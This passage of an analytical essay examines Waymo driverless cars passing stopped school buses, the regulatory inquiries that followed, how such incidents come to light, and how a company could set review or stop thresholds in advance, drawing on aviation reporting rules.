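The August release may not have been the only cause. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before that release. On 12 January a different check, a remote worker, failed. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The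 NTSB has not yet determined a cause, although School Bus Fleet (2026) published its article under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing*.

#### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate. It had found that most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025. The problem therefore continued, but it did not necessarily get worse, because Waymo's fleet drove many more miles in the following year than in the months before the fix. NHTSA's summary gives no totals. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

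Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Austin's cameras had caught other drivers more than 7,000 times in the same school year, but a fair comparison requires the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The school police point out that about 98% of the people who received a citation did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with those people is unfair because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, but all the cars run the same software, so the first few citations were evidence about every car.

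#### Who noticed, and what forced an inquiry

NHTSA responded much faster to a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and submitted the required report on 28 January (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA opened its inquiry that day, five days after the crash, compared with 25 days in the Atlanta bus case.

| Event | Who noticed it first | What prompted outside action |
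|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Cruise's staff | Another agency told the state regulator |
| Waymo car passes a bus in Atlanta, 2025 | Someone with a video | A television report |
| Waymo cars pass buses in Austin, 2025–26 | Cameras on the buses | The school district's records and complaints |
| Waymo car hits a child, 2026 | Waymo | Waymo's own report |

The duty to report worked as intended only in the last case. The bus incidents became public because outsiders had cameras there, which will be true of few other kinds of near miss.

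### Deciding the response in advance

In Austin, Waymo and the school district had to argue about each step while the cars kept driving. An outside investigation is too slow to settle such an argument. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. A company can instead decide beforehand which events will trigger a review or a stop.

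American regulations require an airline that flies twin-engined airliners far from an airport to conduct a comprehensive review if its engines shut down in flight too often. For routes up to 120 minutes from an airport, the limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, averaged over 12 months. An airline whose engines run for 80,000 hours a year must therefore do the review if it has more than four shutdowns, even if nobody has proved that the engines are dangerous.

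For a fleet of cars, suppose that a monitor normally makes two correct interventions of a certain kind per week. The threshold for a review determines how often chance alone will trigger one, and how quickly a real change will stand out:

| Interventions in a week that trigger a review | Unnecessary reviews | Chance of a review each week if the true rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One every 7 weeks | 85% |
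| 6 | One every 60 weeks | 55% |

A lower threshold for investigating alarms takes more engineering time. For an event like passing a school bus while children are crossing, a single case might be enough, at least for a review.

Stopping the cars has greater drawbacks than a review. Austin asked for a pause of more than eight hours a day, including the busiest times. A pause could also cause injuries if passengers travel with human drivers instead. At the injury crash rates that Waymo reports for its own cars and for human drivers, moving 100,000 miles a week to human drivers would cause about 0.3 extra injury crashes a week. A narrower rule, such as keeping the cars off streets with bus stops at school hours, would reduce these drawbacks. Another option is to require two remote workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, although the car might block traffic while it waits.

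Thresholds also give people a reason to misclassify events. An engine shutdown is hard to dispute, but an engineer who knows that one more correct intervention will stop the fleet may be tempted to record the next one as a false alarm. Someone who is not responsible for the project's schedule should classify each intervention, and should have access to the raw data.
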